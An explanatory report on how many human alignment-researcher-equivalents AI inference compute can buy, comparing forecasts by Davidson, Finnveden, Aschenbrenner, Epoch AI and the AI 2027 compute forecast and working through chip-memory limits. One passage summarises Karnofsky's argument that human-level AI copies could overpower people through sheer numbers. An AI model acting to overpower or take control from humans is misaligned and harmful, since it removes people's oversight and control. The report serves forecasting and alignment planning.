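# How much alignment research AI compute can buy: converting inference budgets into human researcher-equivalents

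## What does it mean to count AI labor in human researchers?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to find out when the systems do not. They design training methods, build tests for deception and other unwanted behavior, study the computations inside models, and work on theory for systems more capable than today's. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, so the number of researchers limited how fast the field could progress.

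AI systems now do some research work themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September of that year the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can finish a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take an experienced researcher several days. It adds that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. If that is right, a laboratory can buy alignment research with computing power ("compute"), and forecasters would like to know the price, which they usually state in researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI labor that does the work of one full-time human researcher on a stated set of tasks.

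### Where a laboratory's compute goes

A laboratory uses compute to train new models, run trained models for customers, and carry out its researchers' experiments, most of which never lead to a product. A newer use is running AI models as researchers. Running a trained model, whether for a customer or for the laboratory's own research, is called inference, and the compute it takes is inference compute.

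Companies rarely publish how they split their compute. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, a research institute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI also spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. They found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 12% (Z.ai) and 23% (MiniMax) of R&D compute. None of these figures separates out the inference used by AI systems doing research, which has to come from the same supply of chips as everything else.

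### The basic identity

A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A model performs roughly two FLOP per active parameter to produce one token; parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. Analysts often state a stock of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind's stock at 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s, but real workloads achieve much less. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% of the peak for ordinary training, and less for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating text.

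The identity itself is a division:

researcher-equivalents = inference compute ÷ compute needed to do one researcher's work

One hundred H100-equivalents running at 10% of their peak deliver 10^16 FLOP/s. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs 10^12 FLOP per token. If a researcher's reading, thinking and writing come to 10 tokens per second, and one AI token is worth as much as one token of human thought, then one researcher's work takes 10^13 FLOP/s. The 100 chips would then provide 1,000 researcher-equivalents.

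Now suppose instead that the model needs 100 tokens to do what a person does with one, because it follows dead ends and has to fix its own mistakes. Its capability per token, meaning the useful work in one AI token compared with one token's worth of human thought, is 0.01. One researcher's work then takes 10^15 FLOP/s, so the same chips provide 10 researcher-equivalents, or one for every ten chips rather than ten per chip. Most of the uncertainty in such calculations comes from capability per token. An outsider can estimate how many chips a company has to within a factor of two or three, but an estimate of capability per token could be off by a factor of a hundred or more, and the true value differs from task to task.

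The same total can also come from different combinations of copies and speed. A thousand researcher-equivalents might be a thousand copies of a model, each working at human pace, or a hundred copies that each work ten times as fast. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future with millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Copies and speed are interchangeable in the identity, but they may not be in a research project, since some steps cannot start until others have finished.

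### Equal hours, equal output, equal contribution

"One researcher's work" has at least three possible meanings.

Counting AI labor in human researchers can mean treating an hour of agent work as equal to an hour of human work. OpenAI counted this way when it reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, with eight hours to the workday. This kind of figure is the easiest to produce because a company can take it almost directly from its usage records. But it counts an hour in which an agent makes no progress the same as an hour in which it finds a bug. It also depends on the fact that agents can run around the clock. A human researcher works around 40 of the week's 168 hours, so the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, allows four AI hours for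 each human working hour.

One researcher-equivalent can mean the amount of AI labor that matches a human researcher's output on a given set of tasks. An evaluator gives people and AI systems the same work and compares the results, or sorts tasks by how long they would take a person and checks how many the AI completes. This is harder than counting hours because someone has to grade the work. The result also applies only to the kinds of task in the sample.

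The count can also mean equal contribution to progress, which is the number of extra human researchers who would have moved the field forward by the same amount. Nobody can observe this number directly, since that would require a comparison with a laboratory that is identical except that it has no AI workers. But this is the meaning that matters for alignment, where the worry is whether researchers will solve certain problems before someone builds a system that makes them urgent. More hours and more finished tasks help only to the extent that they bring those solutions closer. OpenAI writes that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its measures of research activity.

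A small example shows how the three differ. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides AI research into engineers' tasks, such as writing code, monitoring experiments and fixing bugs, and scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting unexpected results. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on each kind of task. She gets ten AI copies that can do the engineering but none of the science. They run day and night, and together they finish the engineering ten times as fast as she did.

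The ten copies equal 42 researchers if we count hours, because together they run 1,680 hours a week and a researcher works 40. They equal ten if we count output on engineering tasks. The researcher's usual week of work now takes 22 hours, two for the engineering and 20 for the science, so her research moves about 1.8 times as fast. If a second human researcher would have doubled her pace, the copies have contributed about 0.8 of a colleague's work. Even a million copies could not raise that figure above one unless they also took over some of the science. Toner and colleagues discuss this kind of bottleneck as Amdahl's law, a computer science rule about systems in which only some parts get faster.

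The example is deliberately harsh. In practice, a researcher with ten tireless engineers would change how she works, perhaps by trying five rough ideas instead of thinking hard about one. The gain could then be larger than 1.8.

### When the skills are uneven

Real AI skill profiles are more uneven than the one in the example, where the AI did one half of the job well and the other half not at all. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures from November, when its agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for checks on training runs and 25% for complex coding on the software that runs models. Both are engineering tasks in Toner and colleagues' scheme, so even "AI can do the engineering" is too coarse.

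This is a problem for the identity because its denominator is supposed to be one number. Suppose an AI needs one unit of compute to do an hour's worth of human coding and 20 units to do an hour's worth of human conceptual work. A budget of 1,000 units an hour then replaces 1,000 people who only write code, 50 who only do conceptual work, or about 95 who split their time evenly. All three answers are correct, so a researcher-equivalent means little until someone specifies which tasks it covers and in what proportion.

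If the AI can do every task at least as well as a person, at some price, the smallest of those answers is still informative, because the budget replaces at least 50 researchers whatever they work on, and more than 50 if they spend any time coding. Greenblatt defends the count on these grounds for AI that beats top human experts at essentially everything. Such a system might be only slightly better than people at some things and ten times better at others, so the number of human equivalents varies by field, but a count that assumes the AI only matches people is a lower bound.

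Without that condition, the lower bound no longer holds. If the AI cannot do the conceptual work, no amount of compute does one whole researcher's work, and the division has no answer. One can still count equivalents for coding alone. Greenblatt concedes that the idea does not necessarily make sense for AI systems short of expert level. He thinks those earlier systems may matter a great deal for risk, because they could speed up AI research more than other fields.

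In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives several reasons to expect the unevenness to last for some time. AI has an advantage where training data is plentiful, where memorizing a lot of information helps, where checking an answer is easier than producing one, and where a mistake does little damage. Some alignment work fits this description, such as testing whether a new training method lowers the rate of some bad behavior in a small model. But it is hard to check a judgment about whether the result would hold for a much more capable model.

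A commenter on Greenblatt's post took this further. As the commenter understood it, some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment, expect AI to be relatively good at running many experiments quickly and relatively bad at long, deep thinking. In their view, the experiments mostly help capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, while meaningful progress on alignment depends on deep thinking. An inference budget would then buy the equivalent of many capabilities researchers but few alignment researchers. Published data don't resolve this. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote as of August 2026, but this reflects what people delegate, and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves even if the agents aren't poor at it.

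### Where the idea came from, and why planners want it

The calculation grew out of forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, also written at Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train such a system and the compute needed to run it. Training takes vastly more. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, inferred from this gap that whoever trains the first such system will already own enough hardware to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, by his estimate. He wanted to show that AI no smarter than people could still overpower them by sheer numbers. He assumed a system that could do more or less any intellectual task a person can, so the problem of uneven skills does not come up.

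Davidson dropped the assumption in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy on the speed of AI progress, which follows AI from being able to take over 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to take over all of them. He counted AI as ready to automate a task only if it was capable of the task and there was enough compute to run as many copies as it would take to replace everyone doing it. By this standard, a model that could do any alignment researcher's job would not be ready to automate a field of 500 people if the available chips could run only 50 copies.

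People who plan alignment work use the count to estimate how long it will take. Suppose a research agenda needs 20 researcher-years, which is itself a guess because nobody knows in advance how many approaches will fail. The researcher in the earlier example would need 20 years alone. Counting her ten AI copies by hours gives a team equivalent to 43 researchers, which would finish in under six months. Counting them by their output on engineering tasks gives a team of 11, which would need a little less than two years. The work would actually go at 1.8 times her own pace, so it would take 11 years.

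## How many researcher-equivalents does an inference budget buy on paper?

Several forecasters have estimated how many AI workers could run at once by dividing the available inference compute by the compute one worker needs. Their estimates range from about a hundred thousand to a hundred million. Some of the difference comes from counting different chips or looking several years ahead, but most of it comes from different assumptions about how much compute one worker needs.

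### Reusing the training cluster

Outsiders can often estimate how much compute a company used to train a model, and, as in Karnofsky's argument, the same chips can run it afterwards. Davidson used this to work out how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run at once:

copies = (training compute ÷ length of training) ÷ (compute per token × tokens per second per copy)

Davidson took GPT-4's training to be 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, so the cluster delivered about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so he inferred it from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which say that training compute is used most efficiently at about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. That gave 500 billion parameters, which implies 10^12 FLOP per token. The cluster could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second. He allowed each copy 10 tokens a second, a generous figure for everything a person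 reads, writes and thinks, which gives 300,000 copies.

For later models, he assumed that each generation has ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the one before. Training then takes 100 times as much compute, but producing each token takes only ten times as much, so the number of copies rises tenfold per generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

Copies can work around the clock, so 300,000 of them would match 900,000 people working eight-hour days. On the other hand, chips usually achieve a smaller share of their peak speed when running a model than when training one, and Davidson's method uses the training speed for both.

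Lukas Finnveden, also at Open Philanthropy, turned this reasoning into a general formula in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. Suppose a model has p parameters and needs kp FLOP to produce a token. Training on a token costs about three times as much, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to adjust it. With m training tokens per parameter, the whole training run takes 3kmp² FLOP. If it lasts N seconds, the cluster must deliver 3kmp²/N FLOP/s, and dividing by kp gives

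tokens per second = 3mp ÷ N

The compute per token cancels out of the calculation. A bigger model takes more compute to run, but the cluster that trained it is bigger by a larger factor. The owner of a 100-trillion-parameter model trained for a year could use the training cluster to produce 200 million tokens a second.

A small model needs only a small cluster, but then the rest of the world's chips could run it too. Finnveden combined the two cases into a rough lower bound. He put the world's AI chips at 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s and supposed that people would want a quarter of them running human-level AI if it existed. The worst case is a model just big enough to need that quarter for a full year of training. With m at 20 and k at 4 (twice the theoretical value, since chips reach about half their peak), such a model has 1.1 × 10^13 parameters, and the same chips would run it at 23 million tokens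 a second. A smaller model would be cheaper to run on those chips, and a larger one would require more chips to train. (The last line of Finnveden's derivation has 1.6 × 10^13 parameters, which would give about 16 million tokens a second. The equation above it gives 1.1 × 10^13, so this looks like a typo.)

The bound rises with the square root of the world's compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts that compute above 15 million H100-equivalents as of January 2026. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, this is nearly four times Finnveden's figure and would raise the bound to roughly 45 million tokens a second.

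Finnveden was mainly interested in what the headcount implies about quality. The leading AI companies employ something like 10,000 people. If AI producing 23 million tokens a second did as much research as 10,000 people, each token would be worth about 1/2,300 of a second of one person's thinking. So AI could overtake human researchers as a group while its individual tokens were still poor. Its output would come from long chains of explicit reasoning, splitting problems into small pieces, and generating many solutions and keeping the best. Finnveden thinks this would help with alignment, because people could follow such reasoning step by step.

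His argument depends on large numbers of AIs making up for their lower quality. If they can't, he notes, humans might keep doing most of the research until AI systems "get it" and then overtake them by a huge margin. A later reviewer of *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* agreed with the main point but warned that the exact estimates depend heavily on current model designs and scaling laws.

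### Aschenbrenner's hundred million

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, reached a much larger number in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated from prices that AI companies would be able to run perhaps 100 million researcher-equivalents soon after 2027.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo cost $0.03 per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. Aschenbrenner expected a fleet equivalent to tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips, each costing about a dollar an hour. At that token price, 30 million of them would produce a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the fleet would match 167 million people. He rounded this up to 200 million, then reserved half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million, or 83 million without the rounding.

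This estimate applies the price of a 2024 model to AI workers in 2027 or later, so it holds only if the cost per token stays flat as models improve. Aschenbrenner gives two reasons to expect that. GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 did at its release, although it was far more capable. Under Chinchilla scaling, cost per token grows with the square root of training compute, but he thought better algorithms would roughly cancel out that growth.

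Much of the gap between Davidson's and Aschenbrenner's estimates comes from how many tokens they equate with a person's work. Davidson assumes 10 tokens a second, six times Aschenbrenner's 100 a minute. With Davidson's figure, Aschenbrenner's fleet would equal about 14 million workers. If the cost per token also rose tenfold, as Davidson assumed it would with each new generation of models, the fleet would equal 1.4 million.

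Cost per token has so far been closer to Aschenbrenner's assumption. Davidson's extrapolation gave GPT-5 about 5 trillion parameters, but Epoch AI estimates that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. GPT-5's output tokens cost $10 per million, a third of the price of GPT-4 Turbo's. But Aschenbrenner also counted each AI token as worth one token of human thought. If the model needs far more tokens than a human to do the same work, that work can still be expensive.

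### Dividing by the brain

An older method avoids tokens altogether. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. A forecaster who accepts this can simply divide:

workers = inference compute ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s

In October 2025 Epoch AI applied this method to OpenAI to compare it with its own token-based method. It estimated that OpenAI's inference chips performed about 10^25 FLOP a day, or 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is enough for 116,000 brains. Epoch rounded the result to 100,000 and described it as around 500 times smaller than its token-based estimate. But the token-based estimate was 7 million, which is only about 60 times 116,000. A 500-fold gap would require a token-based estimate of 50 to 60 million.

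The two counts also use different working hours. The 116,000 brains run 24 hours a day, while Epoch's 7 million workers each do eight. If each brain also ran eight hours a day, the same compute would cover about 350,000 of them, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 20.

Given the remaining gap, Epoch's 7 million can be right only if GPT-5 does a person's work on about a twentieth of the compute that Carlsmith attributes to a brain. This might be true of tasks that suit language models well, but it is harder to believe of research as a whole. A worse problem is that the brain method's count doesn't depend on what the AI can do, so it is the same for a fleet running GPT-3 as for one running the best model of 2026. Some people who work on AI also think 10^14 FLOP/s is a better guess for the brain, which would multiply the count by ten.

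### Counting tokens

Epoch AI's own estimate starts from the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day, which it worked out in two ways.

The first estimate started from hardware. Epoch used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. It assumed that these chips run at 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which gave 10^25 FLOP a day. A model with 50 to 300 billion active parameters needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

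Epoch also made an estimate from usage. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and the growth rate at the time implied about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, this comes to 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch added 25% for software developers who use the models directly, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reported 980 trillion tokens for July 2025, a little over 30 trillion a day, so Epoch's figure is at least the right order of magnitude.

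Epoch then converted a human workday into tokens, using an estimate that people think at around 380 words a minute. Over eight hours, that makes 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens. If a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought, dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers.

To avoid that assumption, Epoch used software tasks from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models on tasks with known human completion times. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens a day would do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

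Epoch combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It gave some weight to the thinking-speed approach because METR's tasks aren't typical of all work. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would use thinking about it. Epoch also stressed that the figure covers only tasks AI can already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

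### Capability per token

The 80 million and the 7 million come from the same stream of tokens. What separates them is capability per token, which enters the calculation like this:

researcher-equivalents = tokens per day × capability per token ÷ human tokens per workday

The compute needed per worker should be divided by capability per token. At least one published estimate multiplies the two instead, which would mean that less capable tokens buy more workers. Its accompanying table is correct, showing a tenth as many workers at a capability of 0.1.

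METR's tasks can be used to estimate capability per token for one kind of work. If a person's day contains 240,000 tokens and GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million for the same work, GPT-5's capability per token is between 0.03 and 0.3 times a person's. Epoch's median of 7 million workers implies about 2.7 million tokens per workday, or a capability per token of 0.09.

With a direct measurement of this kind, the assumed speed of human thinking doesn't affect the count. Halving that speed halves both the tokens in a human workday and the capability per token, so the count stays the same. The assumed speed affects the count only when a forecaster has to guess capability per token separately, as Aschenbrenner did when he set it at one.

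METR's tasks, though, are self-contained software tasks, and the token counts come from work that the model can do. Much of a researcher's job is different from this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's staff, in which no model met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Actual usage provides another check. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Most were input tokens, and Epoch converts the total to about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on AI, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. If one digital worker uses 2.7 million tokens per workday, the average Meta employee has 0.4 of a digital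 worker and an Apple engineer at the limit has nearly two. If these digital workers could do everything the engineer does, the engineer should be getting almost three people's work done. It would be surprising if many engineers were, and any shortfall would mean that capability per token across a whole job is lower than estimates based on METR's tasks.

### Changing one input at a time

The table below starts from Epoch's median of 7 million workers and changes one input per row. The starting values are 10^25 FLOP a day, 19 trillion tokens a day (implying about 260 billion active parameters), 240,000 human tokens per workday and a capability per token of 0.09. The ranges for chips, chip speed and model size are Epoch's. The range for human thinking runs from Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute to Davidson's 10 a second. The range for capability per token is illustrative, because nobody has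 measured it for most kinds of research.

| Input | Range | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total chips (H100-equivalents) | 0.8 to 1.4 million | 5 to 9 million |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 5% to 30% | 3 to 17 million |
| Active parameters | 300 to 50 billion | 6 to 37 million |
| Human thinking, with capability per token fixed | 10 per second to 100 per minute | 6 to 35 million |
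| Capability per token | 0.001 to 1 | 80,000 to 80 million |

Capability per token changes the researcher-equivalent count by a factor of a thousand in this table, and could change it by more. The number of chips hardly matters by comparison. Chip speed, model size and human thinking speed can each change the count by a factor of about six.

These inputs aren't fully independent. A larger model costs more per token but tends to make fewer mistakes, so it may need fewer tokens for the same work. Raising the parameter count without also raising capability per token therefore understates the number of workers. The same dependence affects Davidson's and Aschenbrenner's disagreement about future costs. If GPT-5 had had 5 trillion parameters, the table's method would give only 370,000 workers, but they would presumably have been better.

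The table also leaves out how much text a model has to keep in context while it works. In the same analysis of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI modeled how many tokens all the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation, could have produced at the end of 2025 if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, with 128,000. A research agent that has to keep a large codebase and many experiment results in context is closer to the second case. Long inputs strain a chip's memory more than its arithmetic. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI progress, uses memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data) instead of FLOP/s in its calculations for research agents.

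### The count with newer chip data

OpenAI's fleet has grown since Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of 7 million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15 workers per chip. In September 2026 Epoch AI published figures for five large American developers as of December 2025. The last column of the table applies the workers-per-chip ratio to half of each company's chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Workers if half the chips run models |
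|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 13 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 12 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 7 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4 million |

The one-half share for inference is reasonable for OpenAI, which split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025. For the other companies it is an assumption, and it is probably too high for Anthropic, which spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

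The chip figures for OpenAI are fairly solid. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch converted this into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling and the power each one draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave almost the same answer, 1.64 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent here means 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, about twice the H100's peak at 16-bit precision.

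The figure for Anthropic is less certain because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. As a check, Epoch looked at the data centers that Amazon runs for Anthropic. One campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above 1 million is plausible.

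With the larger stock, every method gives OpenAI 1.8 times as many workers as in October 2025. The method based on human thinking speed gives about 140 million, and the one based on METR's tasks gives 4 to 43 million. The brain method gives 210,000 brains running around the clock, or 630,000 working eight-hour days. Epoch's median rises to 13 million, with a 90% interval of roughly 700,000 to 500 million. These figures assume that model size and capability per token haven't changed since GPT-5, which is certainly wrong for the models of late 2026, though outsiders can't say by how much.

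The stock has also kept growing. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. If its chips only tripled, the 13 million would be close to 40 million by the end of the year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its spending is growing fourfold each year. Epoch also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when raw compute grew 2.6 times, so a count of H100-equivalents understates how quickly the potential workforce is expanding.

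If OpenAI had devoted 1% of its inference compute to alignment at the end of 2025, Epoch's median would imply about 130,000 researcher-equivalents, and the bottom of its interval about 7,000. By comparison, the industry's leading companies employ around 10,000 people in total. For that 1% to equal only 100 researchers, capability per token would have to be about 0.00007, meaning the AI would need about 14,000 tokens to do what a person does with one.

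METR's results make this very unlikely for well-defined programming tasks, including the many that alignment researchers do every week. No comparable measurement exists for the conceptual part of their work. Greenblatt expects far fewer workers at first, because the first AI systems to outperform experts may need enormous amounts of compute for each task.

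## How does hardware set the number of copies and their speed?

A laboratory can choose between running many slow copies and fewer fast ones, within limits set by its chips, especially their memory. The faster each copy runs, the less total work the laboratory gets from the same hardware.

### Why memory matters as well as arithmetic

A model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the hardware must move the model's weights (its parameters) from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch AI's analysis of the compute crunch, has a trillion parameters, which fill 500 gigabytes (GB) at four bits each. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can move 576 terabytes (TB) a second, so reading the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds. If the rack served a single user, it could produce at most about 1,150 tokens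 a second, however fast its arithmetic.

The arithmetic for that one token takes less than a thousandth as long as reading the weights, so most of the rack's computing power would sit idle. Operators avoid this by running many copies of the model together, so that the rack reads the weights once to produce the next token for every copy. The number of copies that share a reading is the batch size.

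Copies can't share their context in this way. To choose the next token, a model needs the results of calculations it did on every earlier token in the text. It keeps them in a store called the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), because redoing the calculations each time would be wasteful. Each copy has its own cache, and the hardware reads all of it at every step. When memory is the bottleneck,

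time per step = (size of weights + batch size × size of one KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

For Kimi K2.6 with about 8,500 tokens of context, each copy's cache takes up less than 0.3 GB. Raising the batch size from 1 to 870 lengthens each step from 0.87 to 1.3 milliseconds, so each copy runs a third slower, but the rack produces almost 600 times as many tokens per second. Beyond 870 copies, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding more copies only slows the others down. With 25,000 tokens of context, this happens at 130 copies.

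When a model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens at the same time, unlike when it writes an answer. It therefore has to load the weights only once for thousands of tokens, and arithmetic is the bottleneck from the start.

Real systems are slower than these calculations suggest. Epoch fitted its formulas to 111 benchmark runs and found that the hardware achieved about 65% of its peak arithmetic speed and 30% of its peak bandwidth. Communication and other overheads added 5 milliseconds per step, which alone would keep a copy below 200 tokens a second at one token per step. Operators get around this with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in one step. This can roughly triple writing speed.

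Benchmark runs collected in Morph's *InferenceX, explained* show the tradeoff between speed and number of copies. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 216 tokens a second for one user on Nvidia's B300 chips. On B200 chips with 64 users, it produced 40 tokens a second for each, or 2,560 in total. The comparison is rough because the runs used different chips, although B200 and B300 racks have the same memory bandwidth.

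### Two extremes on a thousand chips

The compute forecast for AI 2027, which Romeo Dean wrote in April 2025, applies this reasoning to AI researchers. Dean expects the leading AI company to have its own inference chip by 2027, with 100 times the arithmetic throughput of an H100, 720 TB/s of memory bandwidth (200 times an H100's) and 17.8 TB of memory. The chip would have as much silicon as 60 H100s, so it is closer to a present-day rack than to a single chip. For comparison, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips has 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 20.7 TB of memory.

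The model in the forecast has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 TB at four bits each. Dean assumes that a copy has 20,000 tokens of context on average and works out the size of its KV cache:

20,000 tokens × 50,000 values × 250 layers × 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 bytes = 25 GB, or 0.025 TB

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. The 0.1 comes from grouped-query attention, which lets parts of the model share stored keys and values.

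To run as many copies as possible, the company would put a complete instance of the model on every chip. The weights take 5 TB and Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches, enough for 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 on 1,000 chips. Each step reads the weights and all the caches, 16 TB in total, so at 720 TB a second each copy generates 45 tokens a second.

To make copies fast, the company would spread each instance of the model over ten chips and run only ten copies on each instance. The ten chips have a combined memory bandwidth of 7,200 TB/s, and each step reads only 5.3 TB because there are only ten caches to read. Each copy would then write about 1,350 tokens a second, but the company would have only 1,000 copies in total.

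The fast copies are 30 times as fast as the slow ones, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output falls by more than nine-tenths, from 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Each step would also have to finish in 0.74 milliseconds, far less than the 5 milliseconds of overhead in today's systems. Dean assumes the connections between chips are good enough for this speed.

(A note in the forecast describes the chip's memory as 360 stacks of 24 GB, which makes 8.6 TB instead of 17.8. With that much memory, a chip could hold only about 73 copies. This affects the first extreme but not the second, which uses very little memory.)

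### The chosen point

Dean expects the company to settle between these extremes. In the first quarter of 2027, it uses 4,000 of the new chips to run 300,000 copies of AI researchers at 230 tokens a second.

This isn't possible with one instance per chip. Each chip would run 75 copies and read 5 TB of weights and 1.9 TB of caches at every step, which limits each copy to 105 tokens a second. But if the company spreads each instance over ten chips, 750 copies share one set of weights. Each step then reads 5 TB of weights and 18.75 TB of caches. At the ten chips' combined bandwidth of 7,200 TB/s, each copy can generate 303 tokens a second, so 230 is feasible. Spreading helps because the ten chips together read the weights once per step instead of ten times.

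Dean checks only the limit set by memory bandwidth, but arithmetic throughput is a tighter limit. The copies produce 69 million tokens a second, and at 2 × 10^13 FLOP per token they need 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The 4,000 chips equal 400,000 H100s, whose combined peak at the usual 16-bit precision is 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, less than a third of that. Chips are faster at lower precision. A B200 can do 9 × 10^15 operations a second at 4-bit precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, which is 3.6 times the 16-bit figure in Dean's forecast. If the new chips gained as much, they could run all the copies, but only at almost 100% of their peak.

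Epoch's efficiency figures give a more realistic speed. At 30% of peak bandwidth and with 5 milliseconds of overhead, a step takes 16 milliseconds, so each copy writes about 60 tokens a second. Speculative decoding could raise this to nearly 190, but compute would limit it to about 160 if the chips ran at 65% of their 4-bit peak. Each of the 300,000 copies would therefore run at roughly 60 to 160 tokens a second. A chip designed for inference might do better than the racks assumed here.

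The assumed context of 20,000 tokens also looks short for research agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long-context agent work now dominates commercial inference, and its benchmark includes contexts of up to a million tokens. If Dean's copies had 128,000 tokens each, their caches would be more than six times as large, and bandwidth would limit them to 58 tokens a second even at perfect efficiency. Better model design could prevent this slowdown. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache to about 35 kilobytes per token, while Dean allows 1,250. Dean's model is larger, which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it.

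### Converting the forecast into researchers

Dean treats 230 tokens a second as around 20 times human thinking speed. The copies also work about four times as many hours as a person, so the first-quarter fleet comes to

300,000 copies × 20 × 4 = 24 million

These are nominal researcher-equivalents, meaning each AI token counts as one token of human thought. At 60 to 160 tokens a second, the count would be 6 to 17 million. Dean expects the fleet to make AI research only four times as fast.

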